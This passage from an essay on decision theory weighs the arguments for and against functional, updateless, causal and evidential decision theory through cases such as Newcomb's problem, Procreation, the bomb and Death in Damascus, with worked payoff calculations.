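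0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70

A CDT agent bets on the Yankees and gains $0.70 on average. Before the predictor speaks, the EDT agent would also prefer to bet on the Yankees, but she can foresee that she won't. However, in the version he published in 2008, Arntzenius called both theories unsatisfactory and proposed a new one, so he was not defending CDT.

Ahmed and Price (2012), in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'*, replied that Arntzenius's example is subtly incoherent. Ahmed also argued in a 2014 book that we should judge an agent by the returns she can foresee from her evidence when she chooses. Once the predictor has told her that she will win, betting on the Red Sox does have the higher foreseeable return. Likewise, someone who sees that box B is empty can't foresee getting a million, whatever she does. Schwarz thinks this saves EDT but gives up the original argument. Judging decisions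 by their expected return given the agent's evidence at the time means judging them by EDT, so the argument for EDT now has EDT as a premise.

Wells wanted a case in which everyone has the same opportunities and EDT's followers still do worse. In his Newcomb Coin Toss, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, which gets her nothing extra. After the coin lands, a predictor forecasts whether she will pay and sets a light. If the box holds the cheque and he expects her to take it for free, he turns the light on. If it holds the bill and he expects her to pay, he leaves the light off. Otherwise he tosses a coin to decide. The agent will see the light before she chooses, unless she pays $2,000 not to.

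Suppose the predictor is perfect and an EDT agent sees that the light is on. If she pays for the box, he must have predicted that, and the light would then be on only if the box held the cheque, so she is certain to gain $3,000. If she takes the box for free, the chance of the cheque is two-thirds and her expected gain is about $2,667, so she pays. If the light is off, she expects to lose about $3,667 by paying and $4,000 by taking the box for free, so she pays again. Because she can foresee this, she pays $2,000 not to look at the light. She then takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average, including the $2,000 payment. A CDT agent looks at the light, ignores it, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

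A defender of EDT might say that the agent only needs some way to bind herself to look and then take the box for free. Wells answers that the CDT agent can't bind herself either, and still does better. In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed denies that Wells has described a single decision problem in which his claim is true. He identifies four decision problems that the example could describe, and says that EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's in all four.

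Even if Wells wins this exchange, his case doesn't count against UDT. A UDT agent compares policies before she sees the light. Paying $3,000 for the box changes neither the coin nor the contents, so she takes it for free and earns as much as the CDT agent. But Wells wouldn't accept her success in other cases as evidence for her theory. He discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can look inside box B before choosing, and says that people who look and still take only one box are the richest. He calls this behaviour "insane" and attributes their wealth to the opportunities the predictor gives them. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend the same behaviour in their transparent version, partly because it makes people rich.

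Weatherson (2024) points out in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?* that for almost any pair of theories, someone can construct a case where one does better on average than the other. FDT's defenders therefore need a general measure of success and a reason to accept it.

### Utility by the prior

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares have no single measure of utility. Most often they seem to mean the utility an agent would get over her lifetime if she followed the theory. But they also mention her average utility over repetitions of one dilemma, the utility that theories "tend to achieve in practice", and her expected utility, without saying from what moment she should calculate it. In one passage they even count the utility she would get in possible worlds other than her own.

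None of these measures shows that FDT does better in general. An agent's lifetime utility depends on the world it lives in. If people burned FDT's followers at the stake, MacAskill would want his child to adopt some other theory. He thinks that averages over time have similar problems. CDT and EDT could both do well too when measured across possible worlds, depending on which worlds count.

Demski answered by choosing one measure, expected utility under the prior. In MacAskill's sandwich example, the best policy by this measure is to eat whichever sandwich he turns out to like. In the transparent-box problem, the measure departs from the usual advice, because what an agent would do on seeing a full box affects her chance of seeing one. By her prior, always taking one box is worth $990,000 and always taking both is worth $11,000. Once she sees that box B is full, taking one box is worth $1,000,000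 and taking both is worth $1,001,000.

Demski defends using the earlier figures by appealing to a rule about how to pose decision problems. He thinks that nobody should state a problem without having in mind a well-specified way of putting agents into it, which he calls the "construction", and that we should judge agents by how well they deal with the whole construction. By this rule, a problem that begins "you see a full box" is incomplete until someone explains how people come to see full boxes. Schwarz instead prefers to compare how agents do in a problem no matter how they got into it.

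Demski's measure answers the charge of vagueness in simple cases. He concedes that it doesn't yet cover games with several players or problems of logical uncertainty, and that the FDT paper concentrated on examples where the measure becomes unclear. MacAskill found it striking that the paper never mentions the measure, and he didn't find the measure compelling. UDT agents do best by it because UDT prescribes maximising it, just as CDT agents do best by causal expected utility. Someone who sees a full box has information that her prior didn't include, and she can still ask why she should choose by that prior.

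### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no theory can do best in every situation. A predictor could reward people who always choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet, but this wouldn't make alphabetical choice rational. Two-boxers think that Newcomb's predictor rewards one-boxers in much the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, because Newcomb's predictor doesn't care how anyone reaches a decision. She "doesn't punish rational agents; she punishes two-boxers", and anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

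They therefore limit their claim to what they call fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They hadn't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, but they also couldn't define fairness exactly. In one of their examples, someone keeps a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent, and punishes whoever does what the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, while agents with other theories may win it. That seems unfair to her, and it would be better to compare her result with how a CDT agent does in a game against a copy of himself. But they knew of no general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another.

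Schwarz objects to the word "depends". If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means the kind of dependence that causal decision theorists recognise, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in box B, which the agent can't control. He can vaguely see a sense in which FDT agents do better in many fair problems, but he thinks this sense is tailored to FDT. MacAskill similarly calls the claim question-begging, because causal decision theorists believe that two-boxing has the higher expected utility, and the dispute is about whose notion of expected utility is right.

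This criticism is correct, but it can also be made against two-boxers. Yudkowsky and Soares say it would beg the question to reject their theory merely because Newcomb's problem "rewards irrationality", since the two sides dispute whether one-boxing is irrational. In 2022 a reader of Schwarz's blog tried to avoid the issue by comparing thought experiments to unit tests, the small automatic checks programmers run on their code. He claimed that FDT passes all of them. Schwarz replied that someone has to decide what counts as passing, and that in his view FDT fails every test in his post.

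Another reader's example shows how much depends on the definition of fairness. In Schwarz's version, Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday, though she can't make him return it. Before paying him, she worked out what FDT would recommend that he do on Friday. It would recommend returning the $9, which amused her so much that she gave him $20 instead of $10. If Fred follows FDT, he compares $20 − $9 = $11 with $10 and returns the $9, but if he follows CDT, he keeps the whole $20.

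The reader thought this was fair by any normal definition, since what Alice pays doesn't depend on which theory Fred follows. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that it depends on what FDT in particular recommends, as in the game with Fiona's copy. If Alice had instead worked out what Fred himself would do, an FDT Fred would get $11 and a CDT Fred $10. If she had worked out what CDT recommends, both would get $10. Across the three versions, FDT loses by $9, wins by $1 and ties, and nobody can say which version is the proper test without first deciding what fairness means.

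### Procreation

In Schwarz's best-known counterexample, Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have a child, which he is sure would make his life miserable. He would rather exist miserably than not exist, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, his father might not have had him. According to Schwarz, FDT therefore tells him to have a child.

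Some illustrative numbers help. Let a childless life be worth 100 to the agent, a miserable life with a child 90, and never existing 0. Let p be the probability that, if FDT recommended against children, his father would have had none. Then FDT assigns these values:

Have a child: 90

Have no child: (1 − p) × 100

FDT recommends having a child if p is above 10%. A CDT agent with the same father takes his own existence as given, has no child and gets 100.

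Several readers replied that the case is impossible. If the father faced the same choice, his own existence depended on *his* father's choice, and so on back through the generations. But the family line has to begin with someone whose existence didn't depend on such a choice. He would have had no reason to accept a miserable life, so he would have had no children, and the agent would not exist. Schwarz answered that the agent has reason to believe his father faced the same choice but needn't be certain of it. He was willing to be corrected about what FDT recommends here, but wanted to see someone apply the theory properly. Nobody can do that with confidence while FDT lacks a settled method for working out its counterfactuals.

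Another objection, from 2022, was that the two agents face different problems. The CDT agent chooses between a good life and a miserable one, while the FDT agent chooses between a miserable life and none. But this description already treats the father's decision as varying with the son's. In Schwarz's case, both sons exist, and both had fathers who followed FDT. One could make the cases parallel by giving each son a father who followed the son's own theory. CDT fathers would then choose not to have children, so few CDT sons would exist to enjoy a childless life, and FDT would look better.

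Schwarz's version applies to an engineer who is designing only the son. The father has already decided, and nothing she puts into the son will change that. If she wants the son's life to go as well as possible, she should give him CDT. Lifetime utility, the measure MacAskill found most often in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, favours CDT in this case if Schwarz is right about what FDT recommends.

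## What judgements about imagined cases can prove

Schwarz offered Procreation as a counterexample, a case in which a theory recommends something that seems plainly irrational. Philosophers often argue about decision theory this way. If the theory does recommend the act, and the act is irrational, the theory is false, even if nobody ever faces the choice. Philosophers have long used the smoking lesion as a counterexample to EDT, and Egan's cases persuaded Wedgwood to design a replacement for CDT.

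A verdict about a case can also be mistaken, so philosophers weigh it against general principles and give up whichever they find less credible. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares portray the standard theories as resting on brute intuitions about cases. Those theories also rest on general arguments such as representation theorems, and someone who finds a theorem's axioms compelling has a reason to keep the theory even when its answer in some case seems wrong. People also disagree about which answers seem wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares present well-known examples as failures of CDT and EDT, but Schwarz knows of none in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a problematic answer. He suspects Ahmed would say the same about EDT.

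### One verdict, two uses

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes an agent who must take one of two boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion times, simulated her and put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right. The agent can see the bomb. She is the last person in the universe, so her choice can't affect anyone's future predictions. FDT recommends taking Left, which would burn her to death. MacAskill counts this against FDT because he thinks the recommendation is much less plausible than the worst advice CDT or EDT gives.

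Demski agrees that FDT recommends Left, but he regards the death as an unlikely bad outcome of a good policy. Someone who would take Left almost never finds a bomb there, and so almost always saves $100. Judged by the probabilities before seeing the bomb, this is the better policy as long as burning to death is less than a trillion trillion times as bad as losing $100. He compares MacAskill's complaint to that of a gambler who loses a bet at overwhelmingly favourable odds and then calls the bet irrational.

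The comparison is imperfect because a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, whereas this agent can still take Right. A MIRI employee in the same discussion described a bet that lets the loser back out. A predictor will pay you $2 if you call a fair coin correctly, and you owe $1 if you don't. But the predictor pays winners only if it predicts that they would have paid after losing. You call heads and the coin lands tails. Guaranteed Payoffs implies that you should keep your dollar. But the bet is worth nothing to someone who would keep it, because she never collects when she wins, while it is worth ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50 to someone who would pay. Many people will feel that the loser should pay, but that may be because she agreed to the bet, whereas the agent facing the bomb made no agreement.

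### Explaining a verdict away

FDT's defenders often respond to a strong verdict by looking for the mistake behind it. One of MacAskill's commenters blamed the reaction to the bomb on a bias about tiny chances of terrible outcomes. The commenter thought most people would refuse $100 to press a button with a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. They suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. If the bias explains the verdict, the verdict should weaken as the stakes fall. It doesn't for Schwarz, who also calls it insane to leave $1,000 behind when the boxes are transparent.

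In notes he sent to Carlsmith, Soares offers a different explanation. He says our intuitions are unreliable when we already know the consequences of a choice, because we rarely do in ordinary life. He thinks a sense of honour usually makes up for this, which is why people feel that the hitchhiker should pay. But the opposite verdict is just as easy to explain away. A reader of Schwarz's blog suggested that one-boxing with transparent boxes sounds right because people grow up on stories in which someone loses a large gift through greed. Neither explanation shows which verdict is mistaken.

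The AI-safety side relies on intuitions too. Yudkowsky presented timeless decision theory as reaching its answers "for reasons similar to human intuition", and one of MacAskill's commenters reported an intuition for taking the bomb. So the two sides disagree more about which intuitions to trust than about whether to use them. Schwarz acknowledges this about his own example, in which a blackmail victim can escape ruin by paying $1. He says that calling refusal insane isn't much of an objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, who call paying irrational, because neither side can prove its judgement "from neutral premises".

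### The demand for a construction

Demski tries to get past this deadlock with his rule that a case must come with a construction, a specified way of putting agents into it. For the bomb, the construction includes the simulation and the predictor's error rate. He points out that the problem can be written in two ways in the statistician Leonard Savage's framework, which lists acts, states of the world and outcomes. One version covers only the final choice between burning and paying $100, and leaves out the predictor. The other includes the predictor and starts before the prediction, and in that version Left does better. Under CDT and EDT, the predictor makes no difference once the agent has seen the bomb, whereas under FDT a choice with this history and the same choice without it are radically different problems.

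Some descriptions are more obviously incomplete. Soares imagines being told that you may have a cookie or a bonk on the head, and that you are going to choose the bonk. If you took the cookie, the description would be false, so you can't learn from it what would happen if you did. He thinks the hitchhiker at the cash machine is in the same position. If the driver predicts accurately, the hitchhiker's presence in town implies that he will pay. A complete description therefore has to include what happens to people who wouldn't pay, which is that they die in the desert.

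MacAskill avoids an outright contradiction by letting his predictor err. Soares replies that any such problem divides into the case where the predictor reasoned correctly and the case where it didn't. Everyone agrees about what to do in the second case and about how to weigh the two, so the dispute must be about the first. Carlsmith objects that a hitchhiker who is already in town knows that if he doesn't pay, he will be in the second case, where not paying is right. Soares answers that this wrongly treats the driver's accuracy as something the hitchhiker controls. But a causal decision theorist thinks the hitchhiker does control it, because the driver has already predicted that he will pay, and the hitchhiker can make that prediction false by walking away. Soares's argument therefore works only for someone who already accepts his view of what would happen if the hitchhiker didn't pay.

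Soares denies that he passes up a sure gain, because he thinks the hitchhiker who doesn't pay loses his life. Carlsmith imagined a critic replying that this is "flat out metaphysically wrong", because the hitchhiker is plainly in town. Soares accepted that as a valid objection to his actual position, though he thinks CDT is wrong about the metaphysics.

Demski's demand is reasonable as a request for information. Another commenter on MacAskill's post asked whether the simulated agent saw a bomb. If she saw an empty Left box, she would have taken it. In that case, a real agent who sees a bomb knows that the predictor made a mistake, and even UDT recommends Right. So MacAskill's description omits a detail that can reverse what a theory like the one he is attacking recommends.

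But Demski also wants to judge the agent by how well her policy does across the whole construction, and the need to describe the whole construction doesn't justify that. Game theorists who draw a game as a tree of moves can look for the strategy that is best from the start, or require each later move to be best once the player reaches it. Demski says that FDT's advice about the bomb meets the first standard and CDT's meets the second. Both standards apply to the same tree, so a complete description of the game gives no reason to prefer either.

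*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, describes a case that specifies how people come to face the choice. Everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is 99.9% accurate then wakes you only if he predicts that, thirty years later, you will painfully cut off your leg for no benefit. You are awake, and the thirty years have passed. FDT recommends cutting off the leg if being awake is worth enough to you, which Bentham's Bulldog finds crazy. Demski can't object that this case is incomplete, so he can only reply that you should choose as you would have wanted to before you fell asleep, and the critics reject that claim.

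### "You" might be a simulation

Christiano raised the possibility that the agent in the hitchhiker case exists only inside someone's reasoning about her, and forum commenters often raise the same possibility about the bomb case. If the predictor's simulation saw a bomb, the agent can't tell from what she sees whether she is the simulation. If she is, taking Left harms nobody and causes the predictor to leave the real box empty.

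Carlsmith works out how uncertainty about being a simulation would affect CDT's advice in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated, and is 99% confident that both versions will take one box. If both care only about how much money the real one gets, then under CDT one-boxing is worth $995,005 and two-boxing $495,505. But if each version cares only about itself, and the simulation ends as soon as it chooses, the simulated agent has nothing to gain. CDT then recommends two-boxing whatever she expects. For example, if she is 99% confident that both versions will two-box, one-boxing is worth $5,000 and two-boxing $5,500. Uncertainty about being a simulation therefore changes CDT's advice only for agents who care about their other versions.

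The commenter who asked what the simulation saw similarly concluded that a person who is selfish in this way should take Right when she sees the bomb, since her choice matters to her only if she is real. But UDT can't represent such selfishness, because its utilities attach to whole histories of the world, without marking which person in them is "me". The commenter thought this was acceptable for an AI, which nobody needs to make selfish, but conceded that it was a problem for a theory meant for humans. Another commenter objected that even a selfish person would commit, before opening her eyes, to taking Left. The first agreed, but didn't know what to tell someone who had made no such commitment and now saw the bomb.

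Bentham's Bulldog makes the same point about selfishness and adds that one can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, in which case anyone who is conscious knows she is real. To answer this, a defender would have to argue that an accurate enough model of a conscious person must itself be conscious, as one of MacAskill's commenters suggested.

A LessWrong user called dxu made a bolder version of the reply, which doesn't require anyone to run a simulation. Dxu argued that every one of Schwarz's cases could be about a merely hypothetical person. On this view, someone who refuses to pay the blackmailer is very probably a counterfactual version of herself, in a world that is extremely unlikely or even inconsistent, so whether she is real depends on whether she pays. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he can do would make him merely hypothetical. He thought dxu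 probably meant that a person's behaviour in situations that never arise can affect what happens to her, but he found no argument that this matters to someone a blackmailer is actually threatening.

His answer to the literal claim is convincing. A simulated agent exists and might wonder which version she is, but a merely hypothetical agent can't wonder about anything. Without the claim about who "you" are, dxu's reply is just advice to choose by the effects of one's policy, which Schwarz already understood and rejected.

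### A twin who counts against CDT

Cases can also turn philosophers against CDT. In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities make a perfect copy of it, place the two far apart, and give both the same inputs. Each can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. CDT recommends taking the thousand, since neither can affect the other.

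Carlsmith finds this "totally crazy". Unless a computer malfunctions, the agent and its copy will do the same thing as a matter of logic. If the agent wants some words to appear on its copy's whiteboard, light-years away, it only has to write them on its own. If someone offered it ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, it would fail however hard it tried. Carlsmith also objects to CDT's arithmetic, by which an agent who thinks its copy has a 1% chance of cooperating expects $11,000 from defecting and $10,000 from cooperating. But if the agent cooperates, its copy will too, so it should expect a million dollars from cooperating.

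Carlsmith thinks this argument works just as well after the copying as before it. It bears on the dispute about causes and correlations rather than on whether to be updateless, because it doesn't depend on wishing one had made a commitment. Someone can cooperate with the twin and still refuse the bomb, both of which EDT recommends.

His own intuitions vary with the details of a case. He feels more inclined to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is his long-dead great-grandfather, who was right 80% of the time and left the boxes in the attic. He feels less inclined to take both if he imagines practising first with play money, trying every trick he can think of, and finding that the predictor is right every time. Each theory recommends the same choice in both versions. His sense of controlling the prediction is strongest when the prediction would match any whim of his, and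 weaker when it would match only his serious choices. He once thought the smoking lesion was a fairly decisive objection to EDT, but became less sure after looking more closely at how the lesion might influence a decision.

Soares thinks the whiteboards seem magical only because Carlsmith uses "you" to mean a single body rather than, as in Garrabrant's picture, whatever is running in both places. He adds that people who cooperate in real life seldom share a whole mind. They may share only the small part of their reasoning that settles a simple choice, so one could predict that the other will cooperate but not what she would draw on a whiteboard. Carlsmith expected the whiteboards to keep seeming magical to him because he identifies with his whole self.

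Schwarz firmly supports CDT, but a case that grew out of a reader's comment in 2022 had a result he called "at first glance, perplexing". Three pilots have the same information and decide by majority vote whether to fly on or divert. There is a tiny chance that cosmic rays have affected one of them, and if so, it would be better to divert. One pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, which suggests that one of the pilots has been affected. CDT therefore seems to recommend that each pilot vote to divert, so a plane with three CDT pilots would never reach its destination. Schwarz thought that, intuitively, they should vote to fly on, as EDT recommends. He also noted that such a case would be relatively easy to set up.

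### What surveys show

In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 31% of respondents favoured two boxes in Newcomb's problem, 21% favoured one, and 47% gave some other answer, according to Carlsmith. So about 60% of those who picked a side were two-boxers. Carlsmith wonders what "other" could mean when there are only two options. Some of these respondents may have been undecided or may not have known the problem well, so the survey doesn't show how they would divide if they had to choose. Most philosophers also don't specialise in decision theory, so the results are weak evidence of what specialists think.

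A question about the standard Newcomb's problem also can't measure support for FDT, because followers of EDT take one box too. A question about the version with transparent boxes would separate the two theories. Bentham's Bulldog claims that virtually no academic decision theorist accepts FDT, while many beginners like something close to it. He argues that FDT's defenders have to explain why the experts disagree with them, but he gives no survey figures. Even if he is right about the numbers, the experts' agreement is strong evidence only if their training made them better judges of these cases, rather than just teaching them to evaluate an act separately from the disposition behind it.

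## Do the two sides describe each other's theories accurately?

A case counts against a theory only if the theory gives the verdict attributed to it. Schwarz thinks Yudkowsky and Soares often get the rival theories wrong. He refereed a version of their paper for a philosophy journal and later published some of his complaints in *On Functional Decision Theory*. The manuscript he refereed may differ from the 2017 text, but the 2017 text contains the passages behind most of his complaints. He doesn't criticize every opponent this way. In *Reading Evidence, Decision and Causality*, he largely accepts how Ahmed frames the dispute between CDT and EDT, although Ahmed's book defends EDT and Schwarz prefers CDT.

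### Impossible worlds

In one of those passages, Yudkowsky and Soares describe what a causal decision theorist imagines in Newcomb's problem. They say that if she is going to take both boxes, she considers one-boxing by imagining that her body takes one box while her decision function still returns "two boxes". They compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

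Schwarz questions this claim. When he considers what would happen if someone took one box, he imagines that her decision function also returns "one box". He adds that Yudkowsky and Soares ignore almost all the detailed formulations of CDT and discuss only Pearl's, which he finds comparatively sketchy.

Their description is closest to the truth for Pearl's version of CDT. In the graph they draw for a CDT agent, an arrow runs from her predisposition to her act. The do-operator cuts that arrow, so when she imagines taking one box, she imagines doing so while still predisposed to take two. This is odd but possible, since people sometimes act out of character. It is impossible only if her predisposition is the output of a function that she is certain to carry out correctly.

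Lewis's version of causal decision theory combines an act with a hypothesis such as "box B is empty whatever she does", and doesn't mention decision functions. Together with one-boxing, this hypothesis describes someone who takes one box and finds it empty, which happens to one in a hundred one-boxers when the predictor is 99% accurate. Jordan Howard Sobel used a special conditional, which Schwarz explains in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*. The conditional is true if the consequence already holds and would still hold if the agent did the act, or if the act would cause the consequence. That doesn't require anything impossible either, and Schwarz says the same of Joyce's and Skyrms's versions.

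A paper can present only one version of causal decision theory without misrepresenting the theory. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) also notes that there are several versions, and presents Lewis's for simplicity.

Yudkowsky and Soares add in a footnote that they rely only on the graph's assumption that the act doesn't cause the prediction, and that any version of CDT with this assumption will give the same verdicts. This is a good defence of the verdicts, but they also use the graph to diagnose what is wrong with CDT, and that diagnosis doesn't apply to Lewis's version.

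Their complaint is stronger when the predictor can't err. They imagine a CDT agent who leaves a perfect predictor with $1,000 and says that if he had taken one box, he would have got nothing. That could only happen if the predictor had made a mistake, which a perfect predictor never does. Ahmed has made a related objection from within academic philosophy, and Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, calls it "a powerful challenge to CDT". Suppose you have strong evidence that deterministic laws govern the universe. You badly want those laws, together with the state of the world 10,000 years ago, to entail that you will lower your hand. You would also enjoy raising it. Nothing you do now affects the distant past, so CDT seems to recommend raising your hand whatever the past was like, even though you can't raise it if the past and the laws entail that you lower it.

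Bentham's Bulldog defends CDT by saying that it holds fixed only which things depend causally on the act, not the initial conditions. This defense doesn't help in Ahmed's case, where the agent cares about the initial conditions and knows that they don't depend on her act.

CDT and FDT still differ in what an agent must suppose. Under CDT, supposing that you raise your hand would contradict a past and laws of nature that could have been otherwise, whereas FDT's suppositions contradict mathematics. Near the end of their paper, Yudkowsky and Soares admit that both theories involve impossibilities, and claim only that FDT's are more useful. Soares thinks deciding simply works this way, as the title of MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) suggests. In his view, a program compares actions so that choosing a bad one would be contradictory.

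### "If I took one box"

In FDT's formula, an agent supposes that her decision function returns a certain output. But elsewhere Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT differs from CDT only in what an agent should think would happen if she acted differently or saw different things. Schwarz objects that many versions of CDT, including Joyce's and Gibbard and Harper's, already define an act's expected utility by what would happen if the agent did it. If Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with these philosophers only about what would happen, FDT is a version of CDT rather than an alternative to it.

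It would also commit them to an odd claim about English. Suppose the boxes are transparent, box B is empty, and the predictor has made mistakes before. If you took only box B, you would get nothing, but Yudkowsky and Soares would have to say that you would get a million. Schwarz, crediting Terry Horgan, allows that when a predictor is very reliable, people can hear "if you took one box, you would get a million" as true, because they imagine the earlier prediction changing too. But people can still read the sentence in the ordinary way, with the prediction held fixed, and that reading is much more natural when the predictor is less reliable.

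Yudkowsky and Soares's own calculation for transparent boxes shows that their description can't be right. An FDT agent sees that box B is full and considers taking both boxes. If she would also take both on seeing an empty box, the value of doing so is:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The second term has a weight of 99%, and it describes an agent who is looking at an empty box. Nobody would say that if she took both boxes while looking at a full one, she would probably be looking at an empty one. Schwarz recommends that they suppose only that FDT outputs the act, and stop talking about what would happen if the agent did it. Their formula already works this way, so they could accept his correction without changing any of FDT's verdicts.

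### Acts an agent is certain she will do

Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that EDT will recommend any act, however bad, to an agent who is certain she will do it. Suppose she can take $1 or $100 and is certain she will take the $1. To evaluate taking the $100 under EDT, she has to condition on an act she gives a probability of zero, which means dividing by zero in the usual formula for conditional probability. They conclude that she can't consider taking the $100 and so takes the $1.

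Schwarz doesn't see why EDT implies this. As he reconstructs it, the argument assumes that an act with probability zero has an undefined value, and that any number is greater than an undefined value. Many people have argued against the first assumption, and he can't see why anyone would find the second plausible. In the paper, Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate beneath their formula for EDT that the agent doesn't consider acts with probability zero. They credit the problem to a 1977 paper by Spohn. A supporter of EDT can reject the stipulation, so Schwarz is right that the theory doesn't have this consequence by itself.

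Yudkowsky and Soares expect a different reply, that nobody is ever completely certain what she will do. They answer with a case in which an agent chooses between $1 and $100, and there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If that happens, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose she almost always takes the $1. Then she takes the $100 only when a ray has hit her, so taking it is a sign that she will lose $900 overall, and EDT recommends the $1.

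The same reasoning works in the other direction. If she almost always takes the $100, then taking the $1 is a sign of a ray and a loss of $999, so EDT recommends the $100. The case shows that a foolish habit can sustain itself under EDT, which counts against the theory, but not that EDT would lead anyone into the habit.

### Death in Damascus

Yudkowsky and Soares's main case against CDT comes from a story that Gibbard and Harper popularised. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death had expected to find him. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death predicts perfectly where the agent will be, survival is worth $1,000,000 to her, and fleeing costs $1,000.

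| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

An FDT agent accepts that Death will be wherever she goes, so she stays and saves the $1,000. An EDT agent also stays, and *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) includes the calculation for similar payoffs.

A CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of her choice. If p is the probability that Death is in Damascus, her options are worth:

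Stay: (1 − p) × $1,000,000

Flee: p × $1,000,000 − $1,000

She prefers to flee if p is above 50.05%. Suppose she starts out 90% confident that she will stay. She knows Death will have predicted her choice, so p is also 90%, which makes staying worth $100,000 and fleeing worth $899,000. In a simple version of CDT, she applies the formula once and flees to Aleppo. But if she notices she is about to flee, she becomes confident that Death is in Aleppo and prefers to stay. Gibbard and Harper themselves called CDT "unstable" in this situation.

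Other causal decision theorists have tried to say where such an agent's deliberation should end. On Brian Skyrms's model, she compares each option with the value of her present state of indecision and becomes more inclined towards any option that is better. When she is 90% confident of staying, her indecision is worth 0.9 × $100,000 + 0.1 × $899,000 = $179,900. Fleeing is worth more than that, so she moves towards it. She can stop when p is 50.05%, because staying and fleeing are then both worth $499,500. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $500,500, which would be right if the $1,000 were a bonus for staying.)

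According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Arntzenius suggests that the agent can reach a stable state like this by using a source of randomness that Death can predict but she can't. Joyce's procedure leaves her indifferent between the two acts, with a 50.05% chance of staying and a 49.95% chance of fleeing. Either way she dies, and about half the time she also wastes $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares then offer her a truly random coin for $1. If she lets it decide where she goes, she has an even chance of escaping Death. But by her causal calculation she can already expect $499,500, and the coin wouldn't raise that, so she won't pay the dollar. They call her refusal "wildly irrational". They also consider how Joyce and Arntzenius would deal with the case, though they omit the technical details, so Schwarz's complaint that they discuss only Pearl's theory is too strong here.

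### Dicing with Death

Ahmed had already used such a coin against CDT in *Dicing with Death* (2014). Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation that defends CDT, sets out his argument. Death can predict whether you will buy the coin toss but not how the coin will land. Survival is worth 10 and death 0, and the toss costs a small fee, d. If q is the probability that Death is in Aleppo, CDT assigns these values:

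Go to Aleppo: 10 × (1 − q)

Stay in Damascus: 10 × q

Toss the coin: 5 − d

Whatever q is, either Aleppo or Damascus is worth at least 5, so CDT never recommends the coin. Yet people who choose a city for themselves nearly always die, while half of those who toss the coin survive.

Lu replies that it is hard to see how Death could be such a good predictor and still be unable to predict a coin toss. Lu argues that Death's predictive power needs an explanation, and that the intuition in favour of the coin fades once we have one.

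In *Dicing with death*, Schwarz responds that Ahmed leaves out deliberation. A CDT agent can't settle on Damascus, because Aleppo looks better as she becomes inclined to stay, and she can't settle on Aleppo for the same reason. She seems bound to end up undecided, so something other than deliberation has to break the tie. How well she does depends on whether Death is as good at predicting this tie-breaker as at predicting the coin.

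| What Death can predict | Average for CDT | Average for EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 − d if she tosses the coin |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 if she goes to Aleppo |
| Only the tie-breaker | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better in two of the four cases and worse in one, where Death can predict only the tie-breaker. Schwarz denies that CDT recommends indecision in that case. Someone who is undecided there can be certain that she will meet Death, so on Skyrms's model her indecision is worth 0. Every option looks better than that, so she can't stay undecided. She can't settle on tossing the coin either, because if she were sure to toss it, Death would have no prediction of her destination to act on, and she could save the fee by going straight to Aleppo.

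CDT therefore permits no choice and no state of indecision, which Schwarz admits is "a little awkward". He still finds this intuitive, and asks the reader to suppose that tossing the coin means losing both your arms. If you were confident that you would toss the coin, you would rather risk going to Aleppo and keep your arms. He suggests that decision theory may give no answer in such a case, or that it needs a further rule for choosing among unstable states. One such rule would favour the coin, because a decision to toss it has the highest value of any state the agent could be in.

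This answers Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about the $1 coin. Their CDT agent values her indecision at $499,500, but Schwarz would say that her indecision is worth slightly less than nothing if Death can predict how she will break the tie. The drawback is that, as he mentions, the problem also arises without a coin if Death can predict the tie-breaker, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Death in Damascus. So a defender of CDT agrees with them that the theory gives no stable advice there, but disagrees about whether any other advice would be better.

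### Whether both theories have failed

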